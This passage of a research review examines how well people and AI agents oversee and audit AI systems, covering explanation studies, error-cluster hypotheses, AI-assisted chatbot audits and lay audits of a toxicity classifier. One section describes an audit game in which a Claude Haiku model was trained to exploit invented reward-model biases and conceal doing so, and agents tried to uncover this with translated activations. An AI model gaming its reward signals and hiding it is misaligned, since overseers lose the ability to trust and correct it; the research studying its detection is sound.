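The proxy task's results alone would have suggested that people would prefer the photographs to the list and perform equally well with either. In the real task, most people preferred the list, although they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. Their 48% is about what random guessing would give, since each question had two possible answers.

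Out of 100 answers from this AI, 25 would be wrong. At these rates, someone with the photographs would catch about 16 of the 25 errors and wrongly override about 17 of the 75 correct answers. Someone with the list would catch 12 errors and wrongly override 14 correct answers.

Explanations helped overall. People who got either kind of explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 46% for people who had no AI. But someone who accepted every answer without looking at the meal would have scored 75%, so people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

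Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because predicting the AI's answer forces people to think about the explanation, whereas people judging a meal can skip it. When another 11 participants did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task. The biologists who tried Geono-Cluster and some of the students who steered a decoder with sliders also thought aloud, so they may have paid closer attention than they would at work.

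The team repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. The pension experiment, the closest recent follow-up by other researchers, supports the warning about satisfaction but did not compare a proxy task with a real one.

Trust can be an even worse guide. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they truthfully revealed its bias.

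### Reading clusters of errors

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the problem of explaining clusters. It tested two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, that cluster photographs to group similar ones that an image model gets wrong. A person then looks at a cluster and describes the kind of photograph the model fails on. The image model was supervised, but nobody had labelled the clusters.

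Fifteen computer science students each examined 12 groups of photographs and wrote a hypothesis about the model's errors for each group, such as "the model misses broccoli on pizza". For comparison, some groups were random selections of the model's errors. The researchers then tried to find at least 15 photographs that fitted each hypothesis, whether or not the model had got them wrong, and succeeded for 136 of the 180. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its usual level.

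The students were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with randomly selected errors. Only Domino was clearly better than random selection.

Students' hypotheses were no more reliable when they fitted most of the photographs in a cluster. Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs on the screen were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about the algorithms' clusters. This is probably because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model detects 70% of trains, with or without snow. It will miss 300 of 1,000 trains in the snow, and an algorithm can easily pick 20 of those 300. Someone who saw those 20 photographs would probably blame the snow, even though it made no difference. The cluster would also pass a test of whether people can spot a photograph that doesn't belong in it.

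The students often disagreed too. Three students saw each cluster. They all gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the algorithms' clusters, and each gave a different one for 30%.

An auditor can guard against this by asking for a fresh sample of items that fit the description, including some the system handled well. Several of the students wanted to see more photographs for the same reason.

### Seventy-one auditors with and without AI help

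*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* reports a study in which 71 students, most with no experience of this kind of testing, looked for faults in a shopping chatbot. Each worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI tools, and about half had the tools first. One tool suggested messages to send to the chatbot, another flagged possible faults in its replies, and the third drafted the audit report.

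| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that exposed a fault, average per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attempts that exposed a fault, all auditors | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Different approaches tried, per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories covered, per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of fault covered, per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Thirty auditors had a higher success rate with help and six had a lower one. The other 35 found nothing either way.

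The suggestions widened the range of what most auditors examined, but also steered their choices. The small increase in types of fault could be due to chance. Thirty-three auditors sent only suggested messages, 21 sent only their own, and 17 sent both. Twenty-four said the tool helped them think of things they might not have imagined, but six described getting stuck on its ideas, including one who began writing messages "that followed a similar style".

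Auditors relied even more heavily on the other two tools. The second tool flagged 275 of the 310 replies, and for 264 of those the auditor recorded the same type of fault. Auditors also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without any edits. The researchers counted only 51 attempts as successful, so at least 224 flags were on failed attempts. Some of these flags may have marked real faults that the auditor wasn't looking for, but most were probably false alarms. Some auditors complained that the tool flagged harmless replies.

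The auditors had all three tools at once, so the comparison can't show which one caused the improvement. The tools also supplied suggestions and verdicts more than explanations, so an auditor could use them to find more faults without understanding the chatbot any better.

### What lay auditors notice

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, started from the auditor's own judgment instead. With their tool, IndieLabel, 17 people without technical training audited Perspective API, a widely used classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

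1. The person rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale, from not at all toxic to extremely toxic.
2. The software takes about 30 seconds to learn to predict how that person would rate thousands of others. It does this by drawing on the ratings that individual people gave for the classifier's training data.
3. The person chooses a topic and sees where the classifier disagrees with their own predicted ratings.
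4. They select examples and write a report for the developer.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. Participants found the problems that experts had found in earlier audits, as well as some that experts had largely missed. The classifier was too lenient on veiled hate that perpetuates stigma and too strict on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Experts can only test for problems they think of, and people who have been targeted by such comments think of different ones.

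When one person disagrees with the classifier, the classifier isn't necessarily at fault. Some participants objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when it was used as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. A developer has to choose between such views, so there is no agreed count of false alarms.

IndieLabel needs a score to compare with the person's rating, and a clustering doesn't provide one. A similar method might still work. The person could say which of 20 pairs of items belong together, and the software could show the clusters that conflict with those answers.

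### An audit by AI agents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, help an auditor find a planted fault. The auditors were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, not people.

The system under audit was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An agent won if its report established that the model knew its odd habits matched documented biases. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the reports.

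Anthropic reports that agents with translated activations won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the translations won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

The translations mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause. They did not help agents find significantly more of the habits. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the documents about the invented biases, searching alone worked well and the translations added nothing. When agents could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later stages, and the translations raised their success rate. The result also depended on the layer, since translations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. The team had also extended the grading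 rules to give credit for evidence from activations, which seems fair but favours tools that read activations.

The agents still failed at least 85% of the time, and Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model. The exercise also doesn't show that people would do as well. An agent can read hundreds of long explanations without tiring, and it doesn't need to be told what a reward model is. A compliance officer might read the phrase "known reward model biases" without realising that it was the answer.

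### How much of this applies to unsupervised models?

| Experiment | What the participants examined | Was it unsupervised? | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shymanski and colleagues | Pension advice | No | 189 people online |
| Buçinca and colleagues | A simulated AI's answers about meals | No | 285 people online, in two experiments |
| Johnson and colleagues | Clusters of an image model's errors | The clusters were, the image model was not | 15 computer science students |
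| *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* | A chatbot's replies | No, they judged replies and not clusters or activations | 71 students |
| Lam and colleagues | A toxicity classifier | No | 17 people without technical training |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Translated activations | Yes | AI agents only |

Only the 15 students in the error-cluster study examined unsupervised output, and all of them had studied or worked with machine learning. The rest of the evidence about people comes from classifiers and other systems and applies to unsupervised models by analogy.

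Some of these findings probably carry over to unsupervised models. People in the pension experiment saw the right answer after every practice scenario and were still as satisfied with empty explanations as with real ones. Someone reading a description of a cluster never sees a right answer, so they have even less chance of noticing that the description is empty. The percentages are less likely to carry over. People caught 63% of bad answers about meals, but that is no reason to expect an overseer to catch 63% of bad clusters.

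### Training, specialist help or automation?

Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must train the people they assign to oversight. A course in machine learning is unlikely to be enough, because Johnson and colleagues' students had that background and were still wrong 27% of the time with the better algorithm. Knowledge of the system's subject matter may matter more, since *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier research in which explanations of any kind did little for people who lacked it.

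Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to train people to form their own answer before seeing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people made the most accurate decisions when they had to do this. Someone overseeing clusters could read a few transcripts from a cluster and describe it before seeing the software's description.

Non-specialists can tell specialists what to look for, and specialists can run checks that non-specialists can't, such as drawing a fresh sample to test a hypothesis. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that connects the two groups. Its designers tested it for three weeks. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, the system's users uncovered faults that others had overlooked, and AI practitioners found their reports useful enough to act on.

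Companies already ask non-specialists to help find faults in their systems. In 2021, for example, Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm (*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, 2022). But *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) warns that crowdwork platforms, where practitioners often recruit lay auditors, may not give the best results. A specialist who works for the developer may choose examples that make the system look good, so the auditor should decide which items to sample.

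The 71-auditor test supports automating the search for things to test more than it supports automating the verdict. The tool's suggestions broadened the search, but auditors accepted nearly all of its flags, including many that were probably wrong. Auditors could avoid some of these errors by recording their own verdict before seeing the tool's. Someone also has to audit the tools, as the practitioners in that study pointed out.

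None of these experiments directly compares specialist help, training and automation. An organisation that can afford only one should probably choose specialist help, provided the specialist is independent of the developer. Training and automation can both produce more hypotheses about a system's faults, but somebody still has to test them on new data.
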